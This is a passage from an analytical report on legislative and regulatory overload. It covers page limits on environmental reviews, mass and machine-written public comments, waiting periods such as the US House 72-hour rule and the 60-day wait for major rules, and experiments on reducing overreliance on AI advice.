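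In June 2023 the Fiscal Responsibility Act made the limits law. Excluding citations and appendices, an impact statement can be up to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is of "extraordinary complexity", and an assessment can be up to 75. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) compared energy-related reviews from before and after the change. It counted every 500 words of main text as a page, while the Council counted actual pages.

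| Impact statements | Mean pages | Median pages | Share within 300 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, 2013–18, including summaries and lists | 661 | 447 | 27% |
| All projects, 2018, main text only | 489 | – | 51% |
| Energy projects, before the 2023 law | 317 | 260 | – |
| Energy projects, after the 2023 law | 269 | 212 | 65% |

Only the last two rows are comparable, and they show a drop of 15% in the mean and 18% in the median. The difference between the 661 pages and the 269 comes largely from counting different documents in different ways, so comparing those figures would greatly overstate how much the law reduced length.

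Even the smaller drop may not be entirely due to the law. An impact statement takes years, so agencies had started some of the later ones before the limits existed. The mix of projects may also have changed. Zapatka and Landau call the reduction "real, but modest" and stress that its link to the law is a correlation. Environmental assessments hardly changed in length, probably because most were already short enough.

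More than a third of the later impact statements still exceeded 300 pages, even though the 2023 law had removed an earlier provision that let a senior official approve longer ones. Mondaq's *Recent Debt Ceiling Legislation Includes Several Significant Changes to NEPA* notes the removal.

### Whether the text moved into appendices

Zapatka and Landau didn't examine appendices, so their figures can't show whether the missing pages were cut or moved there. Appendices were already long before the law, averaging 1,042 pages in the Council's sample, with a median of 423.

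Many practitioners expected agencies to move more material into appendices. ICF's *New amendments to NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023* predicted that agencies would put long technical analyses there and turn the main document into an extended executive summary. The Department of the Interior's *Sample Page Budget for Initial Planning* has a column for text to move to "a reference document or appendix", next to one for text to delete. The department's other advice discourages simply shifting detail from the main document to an appendix.

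Moving text into appendices can leave less to read for an official who reads only the main document, and ICF points out that a short main text still serves most readers. But the whole file is as long as before, and a resident who wants to challenge the traffic forecast has to find it on page 900 of an appendix.

The rules have since become stricter and less centralized. A final rule of 8 January 2026 repealed the government-wide regulations (Department of the Interior, 2026). The limits in the 2023 law remain, and each agency now applies them through its own procedures. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed a rule with hard page limits in June 2026, according to the National Law Review.

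*Page limits*, in NASA's rule of July 2026, forbids using appendices for further substantive analysis. It also sets the margins and type size, so that nobody can meet the limit by shrinking the print. NASA must certify that anything it left out or treated briefly was, in its judgment, "comparatively unimportant or frivolous".

This certificate usefully makes someone answerable for the cuts. But a reader who has only the short version can't tell whether the judgment was right, just as a minister can't see what an AI summary omits. Hard page limits also give agencies a good reason to have a language model do the condensing, which could bring back the errors found in AI summaries unless someone checks the result.

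### Wagner on who pays for excess information

Agencies are also readers, and nobody limits what the public and industry can send them. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued that this lets well-funded parties take control of regulation without bribing or persuading anyone. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

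1. Anyone can file as much as they like on a proposed rule, and the agency has to consider all of it.
2. Courts can overturn a rule if the agency failed to answer a significant comment. Companies therefore raise every point they might later want to sue over, and the agency writes an encyclopedic defence.
3. The file becomes so long and technical that groups with little money can't follow it, and they drop out.
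4. The agency is left facing one side, which is also the side most likely to sue, and some of its choices drift that way.

Wagner calls this outcome "information capture". It can happen even when every official is honest and no company is trying to swamp the agency. The underlying problem, which she calls "filter failure", is that senders have little reason to be brief because the burden of reading falls on the agency. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the pages, margins and type size of legal briefs, so lawyers have to condense the material themselves.

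A page limit can lead a party to drop weak points. In an interview that Wagner quotes, a participant recalled a trade association's dispute with the Environmental Protection Agency, in which the proposals and comments filled about a foot and a half of shelf. To meet an appeal court's limit, the association cut its case to 100 pages, and it later conceded that on many of the dropped points "we were just whining". This is one person's recollection, and it concerns a court brief rather than a public comment. Another lawyer thought that a brief had failed partly because it was still crammed with technical issues, so a page limit doesn't guarantee clarity.

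Wagner proposes several remedies:

- Agencies would limit the length of filings, ask parties to verify their data and keep a public log of private contacts with them.
- Courts would send back rules that an educated outsider can't follow. They would also defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups had taken part.
- Government advocates, subsidies or prizes would bring in missing interests, such as people who live near a polluting plant.
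- A small team would write a first version of each rule, "policy in the raw", before any lobbyist or agency lawyer could influence it. The agency could reject this version later but would have to explain major departures from it.

These were one scholar's ideas, aimed mainly at complex pollution rules. The length limit is the simplest, but a trade association with 40 member companies can get around it by filing 40 comments where a tenants' group files one. Wagner recognises that companies could also evade limits on the number of meetings, through subsidiaries and trade associations, and therefore prefers a full record of contacts.

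Language models make the second step of Wagner's process cheaper. A company that once paid lawyers for every extra page can now add 200 pages for almost nothing. But the models may also weaken the third step, because a small health charity can have a chatbot read a file that it could not have paid an expert to read. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the chatbot misses the paragraph that matters to the charity.

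### Official advice on mass comments

According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the Federal Communications Commission received over 20 million comments on its 2017 net neutrality rule, which concerned how internet providers treat traffic. In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, issued nonbinding recommendations for such cases in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*.

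For mass comments, ACUS recommends software that groups identical texts and suggests that organisers submit one comment with many signatures. The second idea is probably the best in the document, because ten thousand people can still sign an objection and the agency only has to read it once.

Comments written by software are harder to handle. ACUS suggests that agencies flag the ones they identify, store them separately "to the extent feasible" and say in the final rule if they relied on any. It also recommends tools such as reCAPTCHA, which test whether a human is at the keyboard, but a human who pastes in a chatbot's letter will pass. The advice predates ChatGPT. Software that looks for copies also misses letters that a model has reworded.

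Agencies can remove one motive for flooding by refusing to treat comments as votes. Randolph May, a senior fellow at ACUS who supported the advice, warned against treating the number of comments as a measure of public opinion. If 50,000 letters carry no more weight than one, people have less reason to fake them. But this won't deter someone who wants to delay the rule, because staff still have to look for new arguments in all 50,000.

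Some campaigners object to the whole approach. Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned that a draft of the advice might still disparage genuine mass participation as disruptive. The final text explicitly denies that widespread participation is a problem. But the campaigners and May mainly disagree about how much weight agencies should give to the number of people who take part, and the text takes no position on that.

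### Rules aimed at AI

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on AI and lawmaking on 7 December 2026. The amendment would stop AI from replacing human decision-making, and a law made in breach of it would be invalid. This is narrower than a ban on AI drafting, and Krell told NPR, the US public radio network, that lawmakers could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve the amendment before it went to the voters.

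Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced a human decision. If a member asked a chatbot for a bill on e-bike batteries, changed two clauses and filed it, a court would have to determine, perhaps years later and with no record of the prompts, whether the member made the decisions or merely accepted the chatbot's. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says such a rule needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom. The penalty also falls on the public, who could lose a good law because of how someone drafted it.

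Legislators have also long introduced bills written by lobbyists, sometimes almost unchanged. A member who files a trade association's text unread gives up as much judgment as one who files a chatbot's text unread, but Krell's amendment is aimed only at text from chatbots.

Disclosing AI use is a milder option. Clyde Vanel in New York, Alexander Kolodin in Arizona and Ro Khanna in Congress have voluntarily disclosed that they used AI on a bill. Disclosure doesn't shorten a bill, but it could help a drafting office decide where to look for invented citations. But people who are careful enough to disclose are probably more likely to have checked the text.

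A rate limit would cap how many submissions one account can make in a given period. ACUS does not recommend one, though reCAPTCHA also slows automated filing. Under a limit of ten comments a day, a campaign would need 500 days to send 5,000 letters from one account, but only five days from 100 accounts. The limit would therefore need identity checks, which could deter an employee who wants to report a safety problem anonymously.

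| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Enforcement | Must someone detect AI text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page limit on public comments | Idea | The website rejects longer files | No |
| Rate limit on submissions | Idea | Limits per account, with identity checks | No |
| Flagging machine-written comments | Official advice | Software and staff judgment | Yes |
| Disclosure of AI drafting | Voluntary in the American cases, compulsory in Chile's Chamber of Deputies | Mostly honesty | Yes, to catch a false declaration |
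| Krell's amendment | Proposal | Invalidity of the law | Yes, and how much the human decided |

The rules that ignore authorship look more practical. A thirty-sixth bill breaks California's cap whether a lawyer, a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote it.

### Who loses under a cap

Leaders usually decide who may exceed a cap, so a cap can give them another favour to hand out. Publishing every waiver with the reason for it would help, as would giving each member the same small number of exemptions. Having no cap also favours insiders, because the people with the most staff can read everything and everyone else depends on them.

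Another objection is that caps keep out small but useful proposals. *Bill Limit in Legislature*, a 1997 Los Angeles Times article, argued that California's cap would cause members to pass over "good but modest ideas" and might even be unconstitutional. A member limited to 35 bills may well choose a housing bill that will attract press coverage over a correction to the rules for school bus mirrors. But fewer than half of the bills introduced in California in 2023–24 reached the governor, so legislators were already discarding most of them after staff had done the work. A cap makes sponsors choose earlier, and chambers could exempt short technical corrections, provided someone checks that they are technical.

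Limits on public comments raise a more serious problem, because the US Constitution protects free speech and the right to petition the government. Wagner thinks a challenge to reasonable page limits is conceivable but unlikely to succeed, since courts accept similar limits on legal briefs. Who is affected depends on what the agency caps. A 20-page limit would hardly affect a resident who writes one page about the smell from a factory, and would mostly restrain companies and organised groups. If the agency stopped accepting comments after the first 10,000, it would shut out people who commented later, and a campaign with a script could fill every place in the first hour.

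## Waiting periods before votes and before rules take effect

A waiting period gives people more time to read, whereas a volume limit reduces how much they have to read. The wait may come between a bill's publication and the vote on it, or between a rule's adoption and the day it takes effect.

### What a delay can do

The law professors Gersen and Posner (2007) argue in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* that timing rules can reduce agency problems and "deliberative pathologies". An agency problem arises when people who act for others serve their own interests, as when a legislator slips a favour for a donor into a long bill. Deliberative pathologies are ways a group reasons badly, such as rushing through a ban in the week after a fatal dog attack.

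A waiting period can give anger time to fade and journalists time to find a favour buried on page 600. It also makes it harder for leaders to time a decision to suit themselves. Of 29 major regulations that the George W. Bush administration proposed in 2008, its last full year, the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, classed almost a quarter as rushed, because the administration proposed them after 1 June and made them final between the election and the inauguration. If major rules have to wait 60 days, one that an agency publishes after 21 November can't take effect before the next president takes office on 20 January, so the new president has a chance to postpone it.

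The main cost is that the benefits arrive later. Suppose that a limit on a chemical in drinking water would prevent $10 million of illness a month. A wait is worth having if

chance that it leads someone to fix a flaw × cost of the flaw > monthly benefit × months of delay.

A two-month wait costs $20 million. If the flaw would cost $400 million, the wait is worth the cost only if it has more than a 5% chance of getting the flaw fixed. For an outbreak measure that saves $10 million a day, the same wait would cost about $600 million, which is more than the flaw would.

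A delay can also help a law pass. In *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, Fagan (2016) discusses "sunrise" rules, under which legislators agree now to a painful reform that starts later. Fagan adds a version that depends on an event, such as a carbon tax that starts only if temperatures rise past a set threshold. People who doubt forecasts of warming could still vote for such a tax. A government could likewise adopt a measure that starts only if an AI forecast comes true.

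Thomas Jefferson wanted a much longer wait than any legislature uses routinely today. In a letter to James Madison in December 1787, he proposed that a bill's final text should wait twelve months and then be passed unchanged, unless two-thirds of both houses agreed to go faster. His complaint was that laws changed too often, not that legislators had too little time to read them. His plan would also have made mistakes harder to fix, since legislators who found one in the eleventh month would have had to either pass the bill with the mistake or start the year again.

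### The 72-hour rule in the US House

The US House of Representatives requires 72 hours between the publication of most bills and their consideration on the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Legislative Measures in the House of Representatives (The "72-Hour Rule")* (2025) explains what leaders have to publish, usually on a House website:

- For a bill that a committee has approved, they publish a draft of the committee's report.
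- For a bill that has skipped this step, they publish the text of the bill.
- For a compromise between the House and the Senate, they publish the agreed text and a joint explanation.

The draft report doesn't have to include dissenting members' views. Those members get two working days to submit them, and the 72-hour waiting period can end first. Readers may therefore see the case for a bill well before the case against it.

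Until January 2019 the requirement was three days, which could be much shorter than 72 hours because parts of days counted. The House could take up a bill on Wednesday morning that had been available only since Monday evening. The 72-hour rule ended this, but it counts weekends, which the old rule did only if the House was in session. A bill that leaders post at 8 p.m. on a Friday can now come up at 8 p.m. on Monday, after one working day.

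The House can avoid the wait in several ways. Most involve a special rule, which is a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the terms for debating a bill.

| Way to avoid the wait | Support needed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | No member objects | One objection blocks it |
| Suspending the rules | Two-thirds of those voting | The minority party usually has to help |
| A special rule that waives the 72 hours | Simple majority | If it also sets the terms of debate, it normally has to wait one legislative day |
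| An earlier special rule that waives that one-day wait | Simple majority | Leaders have to prepare it the day before or publish it before the day's session |
| Two legislative days in one calendar day | Simple majority | The House has to adjourn and meet again |

A legislative day ends when the House adjourns, regardless of the time. In June 2016 the Rules Committee presented a special rule at 1:23 a.m. The House adjourned at 1:34, met again at 2:30 and took up the special rule at 2:33, one legislative day after it was presented.

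A majority large enough to pass a bill is therefore usually large enough to waive the wait for it. The 72-hour rule protects members most when the majority is divided or its leaders would find a waiver embarrassing. Waivers were already common under the old three-day rule. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported in an old paper that the House had waived the wait to pass 11 of 26 appropriations bills.

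Supporters of end-of-session waivers point out that House rules relax some waiting periods in the last few days of a session. These exceptions rarely apply, because Congress no longer sets its closing date far enough ahead to identify those days. Opponents reply that members need time to read a bill whenever it arrives. The 72-hour rule also exempts measures that declare war or a national emergency, where haste can do the most damage.

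### How much reading fits into three days

At 250 words a page and 240 words a minute, a 1,000-page bill takes about 17 hours to read:

1,000 × 250 / 240 ≈ 1,042 minutes.

A member who did nothing else could finish it in just over two eight-hour days. This estimate works out at almost the same pace as a Senate reading in June 2025, when Democrats insisted that clerks read a 940-page bill aloud. The clerks, working in 30-minute shifts, took about 16 hours, or roughly a minute a page, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate clerks complete marathon reading of 940-page ‘one big, beautiful bill’*.

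Understanding a bill takes longer than reading it. Much of a typical bill is instructions to replace phrases in existing statutes, which mean little without the old statute open. An office could split a 1,000-page bill among ten aides, who could each read their 100 pages in under two hours. But the aide who reads about a tax credit on page 90 may not know that page 700 cuts the budget of the agency that pays it.

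### The 2025 budget bill

The bill that the Senate clerks read was President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. An earlier version, which the House passed in May 2025, included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later wrote that she "did not know about this section" and would otherwise have voted no, the Washington Examiner reported.

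| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | The chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee publishes the AI clause |
| 14 May | The committee approves it after an attempt to remove it fails |
| 20 May | The House waives in advance the one-day wait for the bill's special rule |
| 21 May, 1 a.m. | The Rules Committee begins its hearing without the final amendment |
| 21 May, evening | Leaders release the amendment, and the committee sends the bill to the floor at 10:40 p.m. |
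| 22 May, morning | The House passes the bill by one vote |
| 3 June | Greene says that she did not know about the clause |

The dates for the clause come from Hendrix (2025), *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, and most of the dates for the last two days before the vote come from the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’ heads for the House floor*.

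House leaders did avoid the 72-hour rule. *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R.1)* (House Committee on Rules, 2025) lists it among the requirements that the special rule waived. The special rule also waived the requirement for a document showing how the bill would change existing law. That document would have made the bill quicker to read. House leaders had separately promised to wait until the third calendar day before voting on any major amendment they added through a special rule, but they released this one on Wednesday evening and held the vote on Thursday morning.

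House members had about eight hours overnight to read the final 1,037-page version of the bill, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). At a page a minute, they could have read fewer than half the pages. Greene complained that it was hard to read so much when "things keep changing up to the last minute". This is a fair objection to the final amendment, which contained new deals on Medicaid and tax deductions.

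Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the AI clause. Greene had almost eleven days to read it before the vote, more than three times as long as the rule requires. Leaders added an exemption for state laws with criminal penalties during that time, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports, but the ban was there from the start. Representative Brendan Boyle, a Democrat, said he had raised it in the debate. Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, had even longer to find a clause limiting judges' power to hold people in contempt, which had left committee three weeks before the vote. He too said he hadn't known about it.

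Finding the clause was harder than reading it. Greene's post placed it on pages 278 and 279 of the 1,037-page bill. Those two pages take about two minutes to read and make up about 0.2% of the text. If a 500-word AI summary gave each part of the bill space in proportion to its length, the AI clause would get about one word. A chatbot would have been more likely to find the clause if an aide had asked which clauses limited the states' powers, but the aide would have had to think of that question first.

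The bill also had to pass the Senate, which provided a more useful delay. Opponents of the clause had almost six weeks between the House vote and 1 July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

### California's stricter version

In 2016, California voters approved Proposition 54, which added a 72-hour rule to the state constitution. Its supporters wanted to stop "gut-and-amend" bills, in which leaders replace the contents of an existing bill just before a vote.

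California's rule is much harder to avoid than the one in the US House. A bill has to be online in its final form for 72 hours before a vote, and any amendment restarts the clock, whereas a change made through a special rule in the US House does not. Legislators could waive all of California's older safeguards, such as reading a bill three times before a vote, according to the law firm BB&K. They can waive the 72 hours only if the governor has declared a state of emergency and two-thirds of the chamber agrees, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2016). The governor must also state in writing that the emergency requires the waiver. *Can Proposition 54 and the 72-house in Print Rule Be Waived?* (Micheli, 2024) found that legislators had waived the rule on only one day, 16 March 2020, for two bills to fund the response to COVID-19.

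The 72-hour rule covers bills but not proposed constitutional amendments, so it would not apply to Maggy Krell's amendment to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. Voters would still have months to consider the amendment before a referendum.

In September 2025 the governor and legislative leaders agreed in private on a climate and energy package, which they finished early on a Wednesday, after the normal deadline for new bills (CalMatters, 2025). The session was due to end that Friday. Courthouse News' *California Legislature plans overtime after 'final' day of session* (2025) reports that legislators added a Saturday so that they could vote once the rule's 72 hours had passed.

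Nobody waived the rule, and the public saw the text before the vote. But leaders allowed only the minimum three days, which is a short time to examine the result of months of negotiation. By then it was also too late for most legislators to demand changes, because any amendment would have required another 72-hour wait.

### Fast-track bills and the House of Lords

The United Kingdom has no general equivalent of the 72-hour rule. By custom, the House of Lords leaves intervals between the stages of a bill, including two weekends between the bill's arrival and its first debate. But the government can ask Parliament to waive these intervals. In July 2014 Parliament fast-tracked the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which let ministers order phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The government introduced the bill on a Monday, and it became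 law that Thursday.

The Lords can also delay most bills from the House of Commons for about a year under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949, but they can delay bills that deal only with taxes and spending for just a month. To overrule the Lords, the Commons has to pass essentially the same bill again in the next session. It has overruled them this way only four times since the 1949 act.

| Rule | Length of wait | Effect of a late change | How to shorten the wait |
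|---|---|---|---|
| US House | 72 hours | None, if a special rule makes the change | Simple majority |
| California | 72 hours | Restarts the clock | Declared emergency and two-thirds of the chamber |
| House of Lords | About a year for most bills | The Commons must normally pass the same text | Agreement between the two houses |
| Jefferson's proposal | Twelve months | Not allowed | Two-thirds of both houses |

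The Lords' power to delay bills is the closest existing equivalent to Jefferson's plan, but it slows only bills to which the Lords seriously object. A routine correction to a pensions law doesn't have to wait a year, even if the Lords are delaying a bill on hunting.

### The 60-day wait for major rules

Under the US Congressional Review Act of 1996, major rules issued by the executive, meaning those with large economic effects, normally can't take effect for 60 days. The wait gives Congress time to reject a rule before companies and hospitals spend money complying with it.

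*Congressional Review Act* (April 2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, checked every major rule from the Biden administration.

| Outcome | Rules | Share of 462 |
|---|---|---|
| Full 60-day wait | 261 | 56% |
| Agency claimed an exception | 82 | 18% |
| Too short a wait and no valid exception | 119 | 26% |

Agencies gave Congress less than the required 60 days for 119 of the 380 rules without exceptions, or almost a third. Nineteen of these rules missed the requirement by less than five days, but for 43, Congress had less than 30 days. In some cases, a rule's official start date had passed before Congress received it.

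Much of the problem comes from how Congress receives mail. The 60 days start when the government publishes the rule in its official journal, the Federal Register, or when both houses have received it, whichever is later. Both houses require paper copies, and the House also requires a signature in ink. The Treasury told GAO that couriers sometimes arrived when the Capitol's buildings were closed. Agriculture Department officials said a rule could take weeks to get from the drop-off point to the right office. Some agencies send staff to deliver rules by hand, which takes the health department about an hour each time.

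Even a prompt delivery may not start the waiting period, because the law doesn't define "received". The Agriculture Department treats a rule as received on the day it reaches a Capitol mailroom. The House uses the day its parliamentarian's staff stamp the rule, and the Senate uses the day a notice appears in the Congressional Record. An agency has to announce when its rule will take effect before it knows any of these dates.

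A longer planned wait would fix many of these cases. The Energy Department set the start date for eight rules at 75 days or slightly more after publication, and all eight complied. When it allowed only 60 to 62 days, seven of nine rules fell short, and 15 more days would have brought five of those seven into compliance. The Treasury could have fixed seven of its eight cases the same way. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with paper copies taking a week or two to arrive. All four departments that GAO interviewed wanted to send rules electronically, but the Senate's parliamentarian objected that this would be expensive to maintain and could create security problems.

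The Department of Health and Human Services accounted for 53 of the 119 rules, partly because it sometimes counts the 60 days from when the public can first see a draft of the published version, which may be weeks before official publication. The department says that its Medicare payment rules are very long and that other laws require them to start on fixed dates. It called compliance "virtually impossible" unless Congress defines receipt. This claim is hard to accept in full because the Environmental Protection Agency delivers rules to the same offices and had only one inconsistent rule out of 35, though it has fewer fixed dates to meet.

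Congress can reject a rule even after it takes effect, so it keeps that power when an agency doesn't wait the full 60 days. It has rejected 42 rules since 1996. GAO didn't examine whether members read more carefully, or rejected more rules, when they had the full period. The president has to sign a rejection, and few presidents would sign one against their own administration's rule, so the wait probably matters most when a new president has just taken office.

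### Whether waiting improves decisions

No published study seems to isolate the effect of a waiting period on the quality of laws. Comparing bills that waited with bills that didn't would be misleading, because leaders waive the wait for urgent, disputed or very long bills, which would probably contain more mistakes anyway. Later amendments are also an imperfect measure of a law's quality. A legislature might amend a good law because circumstances changed, and leave a bad one alone because nobody wants to reopen the argument.

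California offers a better comparison because its rule began on a known date and applies to nearly every bill. Researchers could count how often legislators had to correct new laws before and after 2016, then compare the change with the trend in similar states without such a rule. The count would still miss mistakes that nobody noticed.

In some laboratory experiments, people under time pressure accepted more bad advice from AI, which suggests that waiting periods might help. But participants in experiments usually have only one task, while a legislator given three days to read a bill also has votes, meetings and other bills, and may spend none of that time reading it. US senators had about ten days to read the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, and most of them probably never read it in full.

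A waiting period can work even if only a few people use it to read the text, because one reporter, party researcher or county official who finds a bad clause can alert everyone else. Three days after the AI clause appeared, members were already objecting to it in committee, and consumer groups had joined them. Their warnings did not change the House vote, perhaps because Republicans were focused on taxes and Medicaid and wanted to pass the bill before a holiday. A longer wait would have done little to change those priorities.

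Lobbyists also read the text during the wait. CalMatters reported that interest groups lobbied heavily on California's climate package in its last days. A trade association with a chatbot can within minutes find every clause that affects its members, and send each legislator a tailored letter the same afternoon, while a tenants' group may need most of the 72 hours to find a volunteer. But the best-connected lobbyists often know what is in a private deal before the text is published, and a wait gives everyone else at least some chance to catch up.

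Waiting periods may also change what leaders write. A leader might leave out a favour for a donor if the public could read it during a three-day wait. The final text wouldn't show this effect, so a wait could be useful even if nobody ever found a problem during one. But the leader may still include the favour if the waiting period is easy to waive.

### Emergency laws that expire

A legislature that can never skip a waiting period will sometimes do serious harm, for instance by taking three days to release money after an earthquake. But if the exception is loose, skipping the wait can become routine. In GAO's audit, agencies claimed "good cause" to skip the 60 days for 70 major rules. They cited an emergency for only 31 of them, and 28 of those concerned COVID-19. For many of the others, agencies cited a deadline or other requirement that Congress had written into law, which in effect conflicted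 with the 60-day delay Congress also required.

California defines an emergency narrowly, as disaster or extreme peril to people and property from causes such as fire, flood or enemy attack. The definition was flexible enough to cover a pandemic, but it may not cover a bank run, which could leave legislators only a weekend to act.

Blackman (2013), a law professor, proposes in *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws* that ordinary bills wait some months before a vote. Legislators could pass an emergency law immediately, but it would lapse after a set number of days unless a supermajority kept renewing it. Blackman leaves the numbers open and admits that the plan has constitutional problems. He argues that waiting would do little harm because agencies often take months or years to put a large law into effect. This argument holds for a new environmental programme but is weaker for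 a tax change that starts next month.

The British Parliament fast-tracked a surveillance act in 2014, set it to expire at the end of 2016, and ordered an independent review of surveillance powers. In 2015, the High Court ruled that part of the act was unlawful. Parliament later replaced the act with a longer law. This time, a committee examined a draft and both houses debated the bill for months. An expiry date limits how long a hasty mistake lasts, but people still have to live with the mistake until then.

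Legislators may also renew an emergency law out of habit. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. By then security agencies had come to rely on these powers, and a member who voted to end one risked being blamed for the next attack. Blackman's supermajority requirement would make such renewals harder, but it would let a minority end a quarantine law while people were still falling ill.

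### Delays triggered by AI analysis

No legislature described here delays a decision because AI produced the analysis behind it, and none of these proposals for waiting periods suggests doing so. Such a rule might require a ministry that based a benefit cut on an AI forecast to publish the forecast two weeks before the cut took effect, so that independent economists could test its assumptions.

A waiting period that applies only when officials have used AI would be hard to trigger reliably. Chile's Chamber of Deputies could use its compulsory colour-coded declarations, but in most places officials would have to volunteer that they had used AI, and some would keep quiet to avoid the delay. As AI use spreads, the rule would also cover nearly every decision, including those in which a chatbot only corrected the spelling. It would exempt forecasts made without AI, though a rushed human forecast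 may need more checking than an AI forecast that has been public for a month.

Triggers that ignore authorship would be easier to enforce. The wait could grow with the length of the text, so that a 1,000-page bill got a week and a two-page correction got a day. Leaders who disliked the longer wait would then have a reason to write shorter bills, as a page limit also intends. A legislature could also let a fixed share of members, perhaps a fifth, demand one extra week for any bill. Like the Lords' power, this would not delay uncontroversial bills. The minority could use it to obstruct, so each bill should probably face only one such delay.

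AI also makes it more important that the waiting period starts only once the text is final. A model can rewrite hundreds of pages in an evening, including cross-references that once took lawyers days, so leaders can change a bill much later than before. Software can list those changes just as quickly, but legislators still need time to work out which ones matter and persuade colleagues to object.

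## Checks on how AI analysis is presented and reviewed

Extra time improves a decision only if someone uses it to check the analysis. Governments can also change how AI analysis is presented and what officials must do before acting on it. Most of these checks require attention, which overloaded officials already lack.

### Recording a judgment first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In one version, they record their own answer before they see the AI's. A budget official might write down a cost estimate of about €40 million, with fraud as the main risk, before opening the AI analysis. If the analysis puts the cost at €90 million, the official has a reason to find out why the estimates differ.

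Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the experiment that made the idea popular in AI research. They showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to find a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the three forcing designs, people either answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately, or worked without the AI.

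| | Immediate advice | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing made wrong advice less harmful, but people given wrong advice still did much worse than people who answered the same questions without AI. Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that it also made people rely less on correct advice. Judging by the figures in the table, accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing is therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice, as when an official is about to stop someone's benefits.

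People tended to prefer and trust the least protective designs. A ministry that chooses its tools by user satisfaction would probably drop the forcing features.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". But they significantly outperformed only the what-if questions, and no version significantly outperformed the control. In a regression that adjusted for differences between people and tasks,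 the assumptions group was less likely than the control group to give accurate feedback, which reverses the order of the raw averages. The study is therefore poor evidence for either kind of question.

Having people answer before they see the AI's analysis has its own drawbacks. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one experiment, doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first were more accurate overall but were also more swayed by its mistakes. Doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, and sometimes later trusted the AI too much because it had agreed with them.

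An overloaded official who hasn't read any of a 900-page file has no judgment to record, and a guess about its contents would be too weak to compare with the AI's analysis. Writing down two or three questions that the file has to answer may work better. This takes a couple of minutes and would also help the official notice anything missing from the summary, though none of these experiments tested it.

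### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Warnings require fewer resources. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested them on 93 people playing recruiters, 90% of whom were full-time students. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. An AI dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

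The experiment divided participants into three groups, all of which received basic instructions. One group received only these, a second was also warned that similar systems make errors, and a third was instead told that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings and that they would have to explain their choices. Half of each group saw one overall score per applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

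| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality, out of five | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The error warning made people check more. They spent about half a minute longer per job on the most detailed pages, and somewhat less on the overview of each applicant. They didn't choose significantly better applicants, but the task was easy, which left little room for improvement. They rated their decisions higher, though that score partly measured effort, because two of its four questions asked whether they had considered everything and whether they had accepted the ratings unchecked.

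The responsibility notice had no significant effect on checking or on choices. Kupfer and colleagues cite older research in which people who were responsible for their overall performance did check more and make better decisions. They suggest that holding people responsible for how they decide may work better than holding them responsible for the result. A minister's office could ask staff which sources they opened instead of reminding them that they are accountable.

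The amount of detail did not significantly affect the choices either. People who saw a single score spent less time on the first screen (for the first job, 106 seconds compared with 181), but they could still open the pages behind it.

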